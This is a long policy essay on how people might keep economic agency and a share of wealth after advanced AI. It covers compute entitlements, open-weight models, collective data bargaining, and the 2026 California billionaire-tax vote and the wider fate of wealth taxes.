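Such a small stake might affect the government's behaviour more than citizens' incomes. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a state with shares in AI companies gains a financial reason to help them grow. The state could then hesitate to enforce safety rules or break up a monopoly. While OpenAI was discussing its offer, the White House was deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Fortune (2026) calls a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". That description doesn't fit donated shares, which cost taxpayers nothing, but a government that owns shares may later feel obliged to rescue the company. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, though a later Congress could pay for one in another way.

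The government already holds about $27 billion of corporate stakes. This includes an $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). When the government bought shares during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a special inspector general and an oversight panel to monitor the rescue programme, but the current portfolio has neither, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026).

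## Protecting economic agency beyond income

Suppose a former architect receives $80,000 a year from a national AI fund. She lives well, but she misses designing houses, and no client needs her because software designs them for almost nothing. She starts a small firm that uses the software in an unusual way. Only two companies sell models good enough for the job, and both also sell house designs. When one of them doubles its price and withdraws the version her firm relies on, she still receives her dividend, but she must accept the other company's terms or close the firm.

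Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of a society resembling a much richer and almost unchanging Norway, where everyone has a high standard of living but people without capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. Many people would gladly accept such a life. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* focuses mainly on the loss of human agency and potential for social change, which equal incomes would not restore. People with nothing to withhold also have less influence over their government.

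Five questions can test how much economic agency a scheme gives people:

- Can someone take the benefit away?
- Can people withhold something that others need?
- Can they change supplier?
- Can they produce for themselves?
- Can they act together?

The architect does badly on all five. A legislature can cut her dividend, nobody would notice if she stopped working, and she has only one alternative supplier. She cannot run a comparable model herself, and she has no organisation through which to bargain together with other customers.

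With $80,000 a year she can arguably buy most of this. She can rent a workshop, hire a lawyer or save up for machines. But the money won't create a third supplier for her to buy from or make anyone need her work.

### A personal share of computing power

Some proposals would give people computing power as well as money. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* describes Altman's "universal basic compute", in which everyone gets a share of the computing power behind a future model. They could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that governments could later withhold cash, so they suggest giving each citizen a unique key to some computing power, which only that person could activate or lease out. Citizens could then withhold this computing power, much as they could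 shut down robots if they held the kill switches.

The two designs differ most in whether people can change supplier. A slice of one company's model is worth only what that company lets people do with it. Weeks objects in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that private schemes of this kind risk making people dependent on corporations. A key to chips that can run any developer's model would let the architect switch to another developer's model.

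Suppose a country has 27 million AI chips and assigns half of their capacity to its 270 million adults. Each adult gets a twentieth of a chip, equivalent to using one chip for 1.2 hours a day. At a rent of $2 an hour, that is worth about $880 a year. If a fifth of adults refused to activate their keys, the country would lose 10% of its AI computing capacity, and any company that depended on it would notice.

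Most people would probably lease their share to the highest bidder, though. If they signed long contracts with the same few companies, they would have a small basic income and no leverage, and cash would have been simpler. A law could limit leases to a month, so that companies had to keep asking people to renew. Unlike cash, the entitlement would also protect people against a rise in the price of computing. But at the 30% yearly loss in value that Albrecht suggests, a key to particular chips would be worth a sixth of its original value after five years. The law would therefore have to grant a share of current capacity, and someone would have to pay for the replacement chips.

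Security is harder, because whoever runs the data centre can cut the power, whatever the key is supposed to do. Leasing also creates a risk of misuse, since a criminal who quietly collected 100,000 leases would control the equivalent of 5,000 chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to know where advanced chips are and to keep them from terrorists, so leases would need identity checks. Their proposal does not specify the size of the entitlement or how to pay for it, and no country has tried such an entitlement.

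OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes a milder version, a "Right to AI", which would make AI affordable and widely available and train people to use it. OpenAI argues, in a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, that taking part in the economy should not depend on access to the most powerful models. That seems right for someone filling in a tax return, but it is less reassuring for the architect, whose competitors can pay for the best models. How much she loses by using a weaker one depends on the work. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that a little more intelligence can be decisive in races such as quantitative finance, but may add little where success depends on having a particular piece of information.

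OpenAI calls its ideas early and exploratory, and critics doubt its commitment to them. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* points out that the company lobbied against a California bill that included a public computing cluster for startups, researchers and community groups. The bill also contained audits and other safety rules, so OpenAI may not have objected to the cluster itself.

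### The five questions applied

| | Basic income | Sovereign fund | Basic capital | Computing entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone take it away? | Yes, by an ordinary budget vote | Yes, the legislature can redirect the returns | Less easily, if courts protect it as property | Less easily on paper, but the data centre's operator can switch it off |
| Can people withhold something others need? | Only their spending | No, only the state can | Hardly, since the company keeps the capital | Yes, if citizens hold a large part of total capacity |
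| Can they change supplier? | Where rivals exist | Where rivals exist | Where rivals exist | Yes, if the chips can run any model |
| Can they produce for themselves? | If they can afford the tools | If it pays them enough to buy tools | If dividends are large enough, or they can sell or borrow | Yes for software and designs, no for food or housing |
| Can they act together? | As voters and customers | As voters | As voters and shareholders | By pooling or withholding their shares |

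The computing column looks strongest partly because it describes a proposal at its best, while decades of Alaskan politics have shown what can go wrong with a fund. A country could also combine the schemes, since a computing entitlement does not cover rent. None of them creates a new AI supplier, so people's ability to refuse bad terms also depends on competition among suppliers.

### Competition and open models

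Training a leading model is very expensive, but its owner can copy it almost instantly onto any available hardware. Growiec and colleagues expect this to favour a handful of companies, though they give no market shares. *How to Count AIs* expresses less confidence that a few developers will collect the gains, and cites research arguing that AI is not a natural monopoly. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) gives ChatGPT a billion users, but many of them could quickly switch to a rival, so user numbers don't show whether a few companies will dominate. A regulator would learn more by measuring how many suppliers can meet a typical business's needs and how long it takes that business to switch.

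Competition rules could make it easier to switch suppliers. A law might require suppliers to hand over a customer's records and settings, or forbid them to use a customer's data to compete with her. It might also require long notice before a supplier withdraws a model. Providers frequently withdraw versions that customers depend on, according to Raffel's *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step*. Such rules would help the architect only if she had another supplier to switch to, and they would not cover a rival's training costs.

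Open-weight models can provide the missing alternative. Their developers publish the trained model's numerical settings, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can withdraw it. Open-weight models also hold down prices. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a skilled job for $20,000 a year. A company that pays a worker $100,000 would save $80,000 by switching, while a person living on a $30,000 floor could not afford to use the same system to start a competing business. A free model would push the price down towards the cost of running the model.

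In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), Vincent, Prewitt and Li doubt that open models would spread power far, because the best closed models may stay ahead and people need capital to profit even from a free model. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading models, which is close enough for most small businesses but could be too far for a direct competitor.

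Misuse is the more serious objection. A developer can block a dangerous customer from using a model on its own servers but cannot recall a model it has published. *How to Count AIs* describes a published OpenAI model from which users had removed most of the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict open-weight models that have advanced skills in virology or cyberattacks. Drago and Laine acknowledge the danger but fear that restricting access to the technology would concentrate power. They would prepare society first, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and using AI to rewrite vulnerable software.

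A government could publish or subsidise models below a tested level of danger and restrict those above it. An architect, for example, needs a model that understands buildings but doesn't need it to be able to design a virus. But developers often improve many skills at once, so the limit might also exclude the best model for her work. A published model is available everywhere within hours, while the defences that would make wider release safer take years to build.

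### Bargaining over information

People may keep some leverage through what they know. AI developers need journalism, research and records of how people do their jobs, but individual sellers have little bargaining power because information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero. Vincent and colleagues propose that producers bargain together through intermediaries they trust. An intermediary could negotiate payment, how a developer may use the information and what the developer must report.

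Suppose 1,000 local newspapers offer their archives and daily reporting to an AI company. The company can do without one newspaper that asks for $1 million, but if all 1,000 agree to withhold their work, its model will have little information about what happened in most towns last week. American competition law might treat such an agreement as illegal price-fixing, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to say clearly which joint ventures they will allow.

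This leverage applies only to information that developers cannot get elsewhere. They have already copied much of the information produced in the past, one newspaper can leave an alliance to sell at a higher price, and AI systems may learn to gather news or run experiments themselves. A large alliance could also charge prices that only the richest developers can pay, which would entrench the companies it was meant to restrain. The payments might also be small. If developers paid $50 billion a year for everyone's data, each American would get about $150. Vincent and colleagues mention promising early research on groups that share data, but that is a long way from a bargain between millions of people and an AI company.

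Small businesses might gain more by keeping their information private. Drago and Laine argue that if AI can analyse anything cheaply, data will be the scarce resource. A plumber with 20 years of records on a town's old houses could run a model on her own computer and sell advice that no outsider can match. She would lose that advantage if she uploaded the records to a company that later offered plumbing advice itself.

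### Work and businesses of one's own

Governments could also try to keep people's work useful for longer. Drago and Laine would favour AI tools that help a person do a job over agents that do it alone, and would train people for tasks where AI is still weak. They don't present this as a permanent solution, and they expect it to raise the rewards for exceptional talent, which would widen income gaps. These measures may also work only briefly. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI can reliably do doubles every seven months. At that rate, AI would progress from tasks that take a person a day to tasks that take a month in about two and a half years.

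Companies may also automate more than is good even for them, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows with a model. A company that automates a task saves *s*. But workers who lose wages buy less, which costs all companies together ℓ, and with *N* companies each bears only ℓ/*N* of that loss. If *k* measures how quickly further automation gets harder, the excess share of tasks that each company automates is:

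ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

With *s* at 10, ℓ at 6, *k* at 20 and ten companies, each company automates 47% of its tasks, though all would earn more if they stopped at 20%. The basic income in the model raises living standards but does not change how much the companies automate, because it affects neither the saving nor the lost demand from automating one more task. A tax of 5.4 on each automated task would cut the automated share to 20%. The result does not cover every kind of basic income, and one that replaced lost wages might reduce the lost demand. Excess automation grows with the number of companies, so breaking up large employers could speed up the loss of work.

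Other measures would help people who want to leave an employer. OpenAI suggests health and retirement benefits that follow workers between jobs, a formal say in how employers use AI, and shared tools and finance for people who start AI-powered businesses. It gives no figures on who starts such businesses now. The cash trials offer only indirect evidence, and payments led to more businesses in Kenyan villages but not in the United States. In August 2026 OpenAI announced grants to 14 independent projects to test, challenge and build on its policy ideas.

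If AI could run a whole company, starting one might need no skill. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal form in which identifiable people own a company that AI systems manage. Drago and Laine would ban AI from company boards and senior management, so that people still make the top decisions. The first arrangement could leave the architect owning a business but with nothing to do in it. Its profits would also depend on how much computing and other capital she could afford, so unequal ownership would again be a problem.

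If 200 people each put $5,000 into a cooperative, they can buy $1 million of furniture-making robots and decide, with one vote each, what to charge and whom to supply. *Anarchist Automation* (2026) extends this idea to a whole economy. It specifies, layer by layer, how communities could govern automated production as a commons without abolishing the state.

A company with $1 billion of robots would probably make cheaper chairs, so the cooperative might survive only if its members stayed loyal. It could do better if robots still needed training for each task, because it would own the data from its workshop. Drago and Laine see this as a way to keep robotics decentralised, but admit that a single breakthrough could end the advantage. The economy-wide commons is still only a proposal.

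### Guarantees in a constitution

Drago and Laine also suggest that constitutions could require governments to meet people's basic needs. This addresses the first of the five questions and does little for the other four. But people who cannot count on next month's income will hesitate to refuse a bad contract or join a boycott.

If a constitution promises only to meet "basic needs", the government of the day can decide what those are. It has less discretion if the constitution promises every adult an equal share of 12% of national income, paid monthly, and forbids officials to stop anyone's payment without a court order. But this formula would also prevent a legislature from spending the money elsewhere when it has good reason to, such as a war or an epidemic. An emergency clause would solve that problem, but a government that wanted to cut the payment could then declare an emergency.

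No court has yet had to enforce a constitutional right to a universal basic income, and an order to pay would work only if officials obeyed it. Slow courts are a problem even under an honest government. Drago and Laine warn that an executive equipped with AI could act much faster than courts and legislatures, and want both to speed up. Until they do, the guarantee should require payments to continue during a case, because few people who depend on a monthly payment can wait two years for a judgment.

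## Getting limits and floors enacted and keeping them

Courts can enforce a guarantee only after voters or legislators have adopted it. In November 2026 Californians voted on a state wealth tax, the biggest test of one in America so far. They rejected it and, on the same ballot, made future wealth taxes harder to introduce.

### The California campaign

The trade union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West proposed Proposition 40, the one-time 5% tax on billionaires, to replace federal money that California's health services were losing, so it reserved 90% of the revenue for health care. The union collected more than 1.5 million signatures, though it needed only 874,641, and spent about $31 million to get the measure on the ballot, according to Greene (2026), in *Controversial Billionaire Tax Will Appear on California Ballot This Fall*.

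Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, was one of the tax's earliest opponents. He said he would support a national tax on billionaires, but that a state tax would drive them to Texas or Florida. In June the union offered to withdraw the measure if he backed a law with a 2% rate. By the union's method, that rate would have raised about $40 billion instead of $100 billion. Newsom's office replied that the tax was still fundamentally flawed, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), and the talks collapsed.

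The state Democratic Party and Bernie Sanders endorsed Proposition 40. But the party's candidate for governor opposed it, as did the California Teachers Association, which argued that a one-time tax would not solve the state's budget problems. The measure probably lost some allies because it reserved nearly all the money for health care, which would have left little or nothing for schools, housing and the police.

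Opponents of Proposition 40, California's billionaire tax, spent $378 million, more than ten times as much as supporters (Hwang 2026, *It's official*). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave over $100 million. Part of the money went to two rival measures, Propositions 41 and 42, written to conflict with the tax. If either had won more "yes" votes than Proposition 40, courts could have blocked the tax even if a majority had voted for it (Newsweek 2026, *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide*). The union had spent most of its funds on gathering signatures, so it could hardly answer advertisements claiming that the tax was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts (Kiernan 2026, *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*).

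Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%. They also rejected Proposition 41 but approved Proposition 42, which was ahead by 2.6 percentage points with nearly all votes counted. Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property, along with most retroactive taxes. Legislators cannot override the ban, so only another statewide vote can remove it.

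The campaign cost the people who would have owed the tax far less than the tax itself would have. If the tax would have cost them $100 billion, spending $378 million made sense as long as it lowered the chance of passage by 0.4 percentage points. If the tax would have cost them $40 billion, the spending had to lower the chance by about one point.

Mark Zuckerberg also prepared for the tax to pass. Despite earlier reports that he had left California, he agreed in October to stay there for eight years. In return, Meta would give him non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company. A wealth tax does little to limit a founder's power if the company can preserve his voting control in this way.

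### Money or bad design

Gabriel Zucman, who supported the tax, blames the opponents' money. In *Why Did California's Billionaire Tax Fail to Surf the Blue Wave?*, Speck (2026) quotes his view that a "deluge of ads" could easily have decided so close a vote. This is plausible because the tax was losing by about 630,000 votes out of 11 million when the Associated Press called the result, so the ads needed to have changed only about 315,000 people's minds. Experiments also suggest that campaigns persuade more people on ballot measures than in general elections between parties.

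Support did fall during the campaign. Polls by the Public Policy Institute of California put the tax ahead by 52% to 46% in early September and behind by the same margin in mid-October, according to Main Street Independent's *PPIC poll shows 52% of likely voters opposing Proposition 40* (2026). The early support may have been shallow, though, since likely voters in September also leaned towards both measures that could cancel the tax, according to LAist's *California billionaires tax has slim lead in new poll* (2026).

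Others think voters judged this particular tax badly designed. In a survey that Speck lists, 71% of economists and 85% of accountants opposed it, although 60% of tax lawyers were in favour. Published forecasts ranged from $100 billion in revenue to a net loss of $38.9 billion. Croucher (2026) argues in *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* that "no" looks like the safer vote when experts cannot agree whether a tax would make the state richer or poorer. The tax also trailed Democratic candidates by the most in counties where people were most likely to know a billionaire or work for one. Worry about local jobs would explain that pattern, whereas statewide advertising does not.

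The defeat of Proposition 41 shows that the billionaires' money could not secure every result they wanted. This fits the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber's argument in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business money is much better at blocking ballot measures than at passing them. Proposition 42 is a partial exception. Billionaires put $159 million into it, but its backers had also named it the Retirement and Personal Savings Protection Act, and firefighters' and police unions promoted it as a way to protect pensions, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang's *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026).

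The two explanations overlap, because opponents spent much of their money telling voters about the design. Even the claim about retirement accounts had some basis. Proposition 40 applied only to billionaires, but it would also have removed a limit in California's constitution on taxing intangible property such as shares, making later taxes easier to impose, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Billionaire Wealth Tax*. A single vote cannot show how a better design would have fared against the same spending. The union's allies believe minor adjustments would have won the vote, and *Billionaire Tax, Take Two?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the second attempt they are considering. If they run a revised tax in 2028 against a similar campaign, the result will be better evidence of how much the design mattered than further argument about 2026.

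### Voters accept taxes on high incomes

On the same day, voters in three states supported higher income taxes on the rich. Peck (2026) reports in *Tax the rich takes off, sort of* that legislatures in Maine, Rhode Island and Hawaii had raised such taxes earlier in the year.

| Vote | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2026 | One-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth | Rejected, 52.8% to 47.2% |
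| California, November 2026 | Make higher income tax rates for the top 2% permanent | Approved |
| Washington, November 2026 | Repeal a new 9.9% tax on income above $1 million | Rejected, so the tax stays |
| Colorado, November 2026 | Replace a flat income tax with rates of up to 8.4% | Approved |
| Switzerland, November 2025 | 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs | Rejected by 78% |
| French National Assembly, October 2025 | Yearly minimum tax of 2% on fortunes above €100 million | Rejected, 228 to 172 |

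These results rule out the idea that American voters simply dislike taxing the rich. Campaign spending may still have mattered in California, because the campaigns in Washington and Colorado were far cheaper. Voters did not want higher taxes generally. The new rates cut taxes for most people in Colorado, and Florida voters approved a very large cut in property taxes.

Income taxes barely limit the largest fortunes. Under Washington's new tax, an unmarried surgeon who earns $2 million owes $99,000, while a founder with $10 billion of shares who takes a salary of $900,000 and sells nothing owes nothing. *California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) estimates that the state's billionaires pay about 0.2% of their wealth a year in state income tax. Saez was an unpaid adviser on the design of Proposition 40. Voters have therefore been willing to tax well-paid people to fund a floor, but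 have yet to approve a tax that would limit the largest fortunes.

Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna have proposed a federal tax of 5% a year on fortunes above $1 billion (Rainey 2026, *Democrats Eye New Wealth Taxes, Even as California Ballot Initiative Falters*). Even if Congress passed the tax, it would need to survive the Supreme Court. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and the Court has never decided whether a wealth tax is direct. If it is, a state with 10% of Americans but only 1% of billionaire wealth would have to supply 10% of the revenue, so its billionaires would face ten times the average rate.

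### What happened to wealth taxes in Europe

The Swiss proposal came from the youth wing of the Social Democrats, who wanted to spend the money on climate policy. Every canton already has a wealth tax, so Swiss voters are not hostile to all taxes on wealth. But the cantonal taxes have low rates and many people pay them, whereas the proposal would have taxed very large inheritances at 50% above the threshold, with no exemption for family firms. Owners warned that they would have to sell their companies or leave.

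The French minimum tax never had a firm majority in parliament. When the Assembly first passed it, by 116 votes to 39, most of the 577 deputies did not vote either way, and the Senate later rejected it by 188 to 129. An Ifop poll for the Socialist Party found 86% of French people in favour a month before the Assembly reversed itself in October 2025. Parliament can evidently ignore very strong public support, at least when few voters choose a party because of the issue.

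Most older wealth taxes have disappeared. Twelve OECD countries taxed individuals' net wealth every year in 1990, but only four did in 2017 (OECD, *The Role and Design of Net Wealth Taxes in the OECD*, 2018). France replaced its tax with one on real estate in 2018, which left Norway, Spain and Switzerland.

Lobbying by rich people is one reason governments have dropped wealth taxes. Another is that governments had exempted so many assets that the taxes raised little money, and owners who could not use the exemptions had a fair complaint. In Germany, officials valued land at decades-old prices but shares at current ones. The constitutional court ruled in 1995 that this treated owners unequally, and parliament let the tax lapse rather than revalue the land. This matters for taxing AI companies, because a poor valuation rule can give a court grounds to strike down the whole tax.

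Governments can restore a wealth tax after repealing it. Spain in effect abolished its tax in 2008, brought it back in 2011 as a temporary measure during the debt crisis, and still collects it.

### What AI companies have offered

AI companies have proposed far more than they have committed to. In October 2025 Anthropic published policy ideas to study, sorted by how severe AI's effects turn out to be. They range from retraining grants to national wealth funds that own AI shares. OpenAI's 2026 industrial policy paper suggests creating a public wealth fund and shifting taxation from wages towards capital. Neither company would have to pay anything unless a legislature acted. OpenAI's more concrete offer of a 5% stake for the government depended on its rivals doing the same.

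Their actual commitments are mainly philanthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that all of the company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That is an unusually large share, but a co-founder with $10 billion would still keep $2 billion and choose who received the other $8 billion, so the pledge reduces the donor's fortune more than their influence. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to medical research and protection against AI's risks. These may be excellent uses of the money, but they don't give citizens a claim on it or an income they could live on.

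A more binding option is a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company signs a contract now to give away a share of any extraordinary profits later. A company that promised 20% of annual profits above 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion, would owe nothing if it made $200 billion and $160 billion if it made $2 trillion. Companies might agree because such profits are unlikely, so signing costs little today. No leading developer is known to have signed one, and OpenAI's abandoned cap on investors' returns shows that companies can renegotiate even formal limits when they need capital.

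Amodei also argues that billionaires should support well-designed progressive taxes, because otherwise they will get bad ones "designed by a mob". California's billionaires had that choice in 2026. Many of them could plausibly say that Proposition 40 was badly designed, but the alternative they financed was a ban that also covers well-designed taxes.

### What people tell pollsters

Americans' support for limits and floors depends heavily on who would pay. In a recent Pew poll that Peck cites, 60% said they paid more than their fair share of tax, and about as many said it bothered them a lot that wealthy people did not pay theirs. In a 2020 Pew survey, 54% opposed a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult and 45% favoured it. In a 2017 survey by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48% supported a basic income for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Most of those supporters wanted the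 companies that gain from AI to pay for it, and fewer than half would accept higher taxes themselves.

These surveys of basic income predate modern AI, so opinion may have changed a lot since. The California polls are a better guide to how such support holds up. An actual measure attracts opponents as soon as it is drafted, which a general question about billionaires does not.

### Acting early or waiting

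The main argument for acting now is that citizens' leverage may shrink as machines take over their work. Croucher adds that each new fortune makes a tax more tempting but also gives the fortune's owner more money to fight the tax.

The case for waiting is that nobody knows how AI will turn out. If it proves to be only a useful tool, a heavy capital tax could slow investment and lower wages for decades. A crisis may also make reform easier. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that democracy and inequality did not by themselves lead to high taxes on the rich. Governments introduced them mostly during the world wars, when people argued that the rich should pay because everyone else was fighting. Mass job losses might create a similar sense of unequal sacrifice. But those governments needed millions of soldiers, and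 a government that depended on machines would have less reason to respond to public demands.

A rough calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Enacting a policy now is better than waiting if:

p(1 − q)B > (1 − p)C

Here p is the chance that AI concentrates wealth severely, q is the chance that a legislature could still pass the policy once that is clear, B is the policy's benefit in that case, and C is its cost if it proves unnecessary. Suppose p is 10%, B is 20% of national income and C is 0.5%. If q is 60%, the left side is 0.8% of national income and the right side is 0.45%, so acting now is better. If q is 90%, the left side drops to 0.2% and waiting is better. People who agree about AI can therefore disagree about timing if they differ on how long democracy will be able to respond.

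This formula leaves out the risk that an early attempt will fail and leave its supporters worse off, as happened in California when the union provoked Proposition 42. Wesley Hussey, a political scientist quoted by ABC News, doubts that a more favourable electorate will come along soon.

A legislature could avoid part of the dilemma by passing a law that takes effect only under set conditions. For example, a levy on large companies might start if the labour share stayed below 45% for two years, compared with 52.7% in late 2026. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment rate is high enough. Such a law costs little if AI's effects are mild, and legislators can adopt it before anyone knows exactly who will have to pay. But owners who see the threshold approaching have a strong reason to get the law repealed, and by then they may be rich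 enough to succeed.

### Rules that are hard to reverse

A policy adopted early is useful only if it lasts until people need it. Lawmakers can protect it in several ways, but owners of large fortunes can use the same methods.

| Device | How it can protect a floor | How it can protect a fortune |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that only voters can change | Legislators cannot cut a dividend in the yearly budget | Proposition 42 stops legislators from taxing financial assets |
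| A two-thirds requirement | A bare majority cannot reduce payments | California's legislature has needed two-thirds to raise taxes since 1978 |
| Property rights | The state must compensate citizens if it takes their shares | Founders can demand compensation for a compulsory transfer of shares |
| A ban on retroactive laws | The state cannot reclaim money it has already paid | Owners can leave before a tax takes effect |
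| A treaty | Countries cannot quietly drop a common minimum tax | A country may lose the right to tax people who move away |

Proposition 42's ban mainly restrains legislators rather than voters. Proposition 40 would have changed the state constitution, so its supporters always needed the kind of vote that could undo the ban. A second version could repeal Proposition 42 and impose a tax together, with the same simple majority. Yu and colleagues point out that many Democratic leaders wanted the rich to pay more but disliked how the union had written its tax, and the ban now prevents them from writing a better one.

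Policies can also last without special legal protection if enough people feel entitled to them. Franklin Roosevelt insisted that American workers pay contributions towards their state pensions so that "no damn politician" could scrap the programme, and none has in the nine decades since. A floor could copy this by giving each person an account and a yearly statement of what the public fund owes them. But legislators have cut Alaska's dividend even though Alaskans already regard it as theirs, so a feeling of ownership protects a payment best when that payment does not compete with schools for the same money.

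Entrenching a policy also entrenches its mistakes, such as a payment that proves too low after full automation. A law can reduce this risk by making the policy's principle harder to change than its numbers. It might require a popular vote to abolish the payment but let two-thirds of the legislature change its size for up to two years.

Constitutional protection for a guaranteed payment also has to cover its funding. Suppose California's constitution guaranteed each of the state's 30 million or so adults $12,000 a year and kept Proposition 42. The payments would cost about $360 billion a year, or 2.7 times what the state now collects in income tax, and the income tax would bring in less as machines replaced workers. Proposition 42, also part of the constitution, would bar the state from introducing a new tax on shares, the most obvious way to fund the payments.
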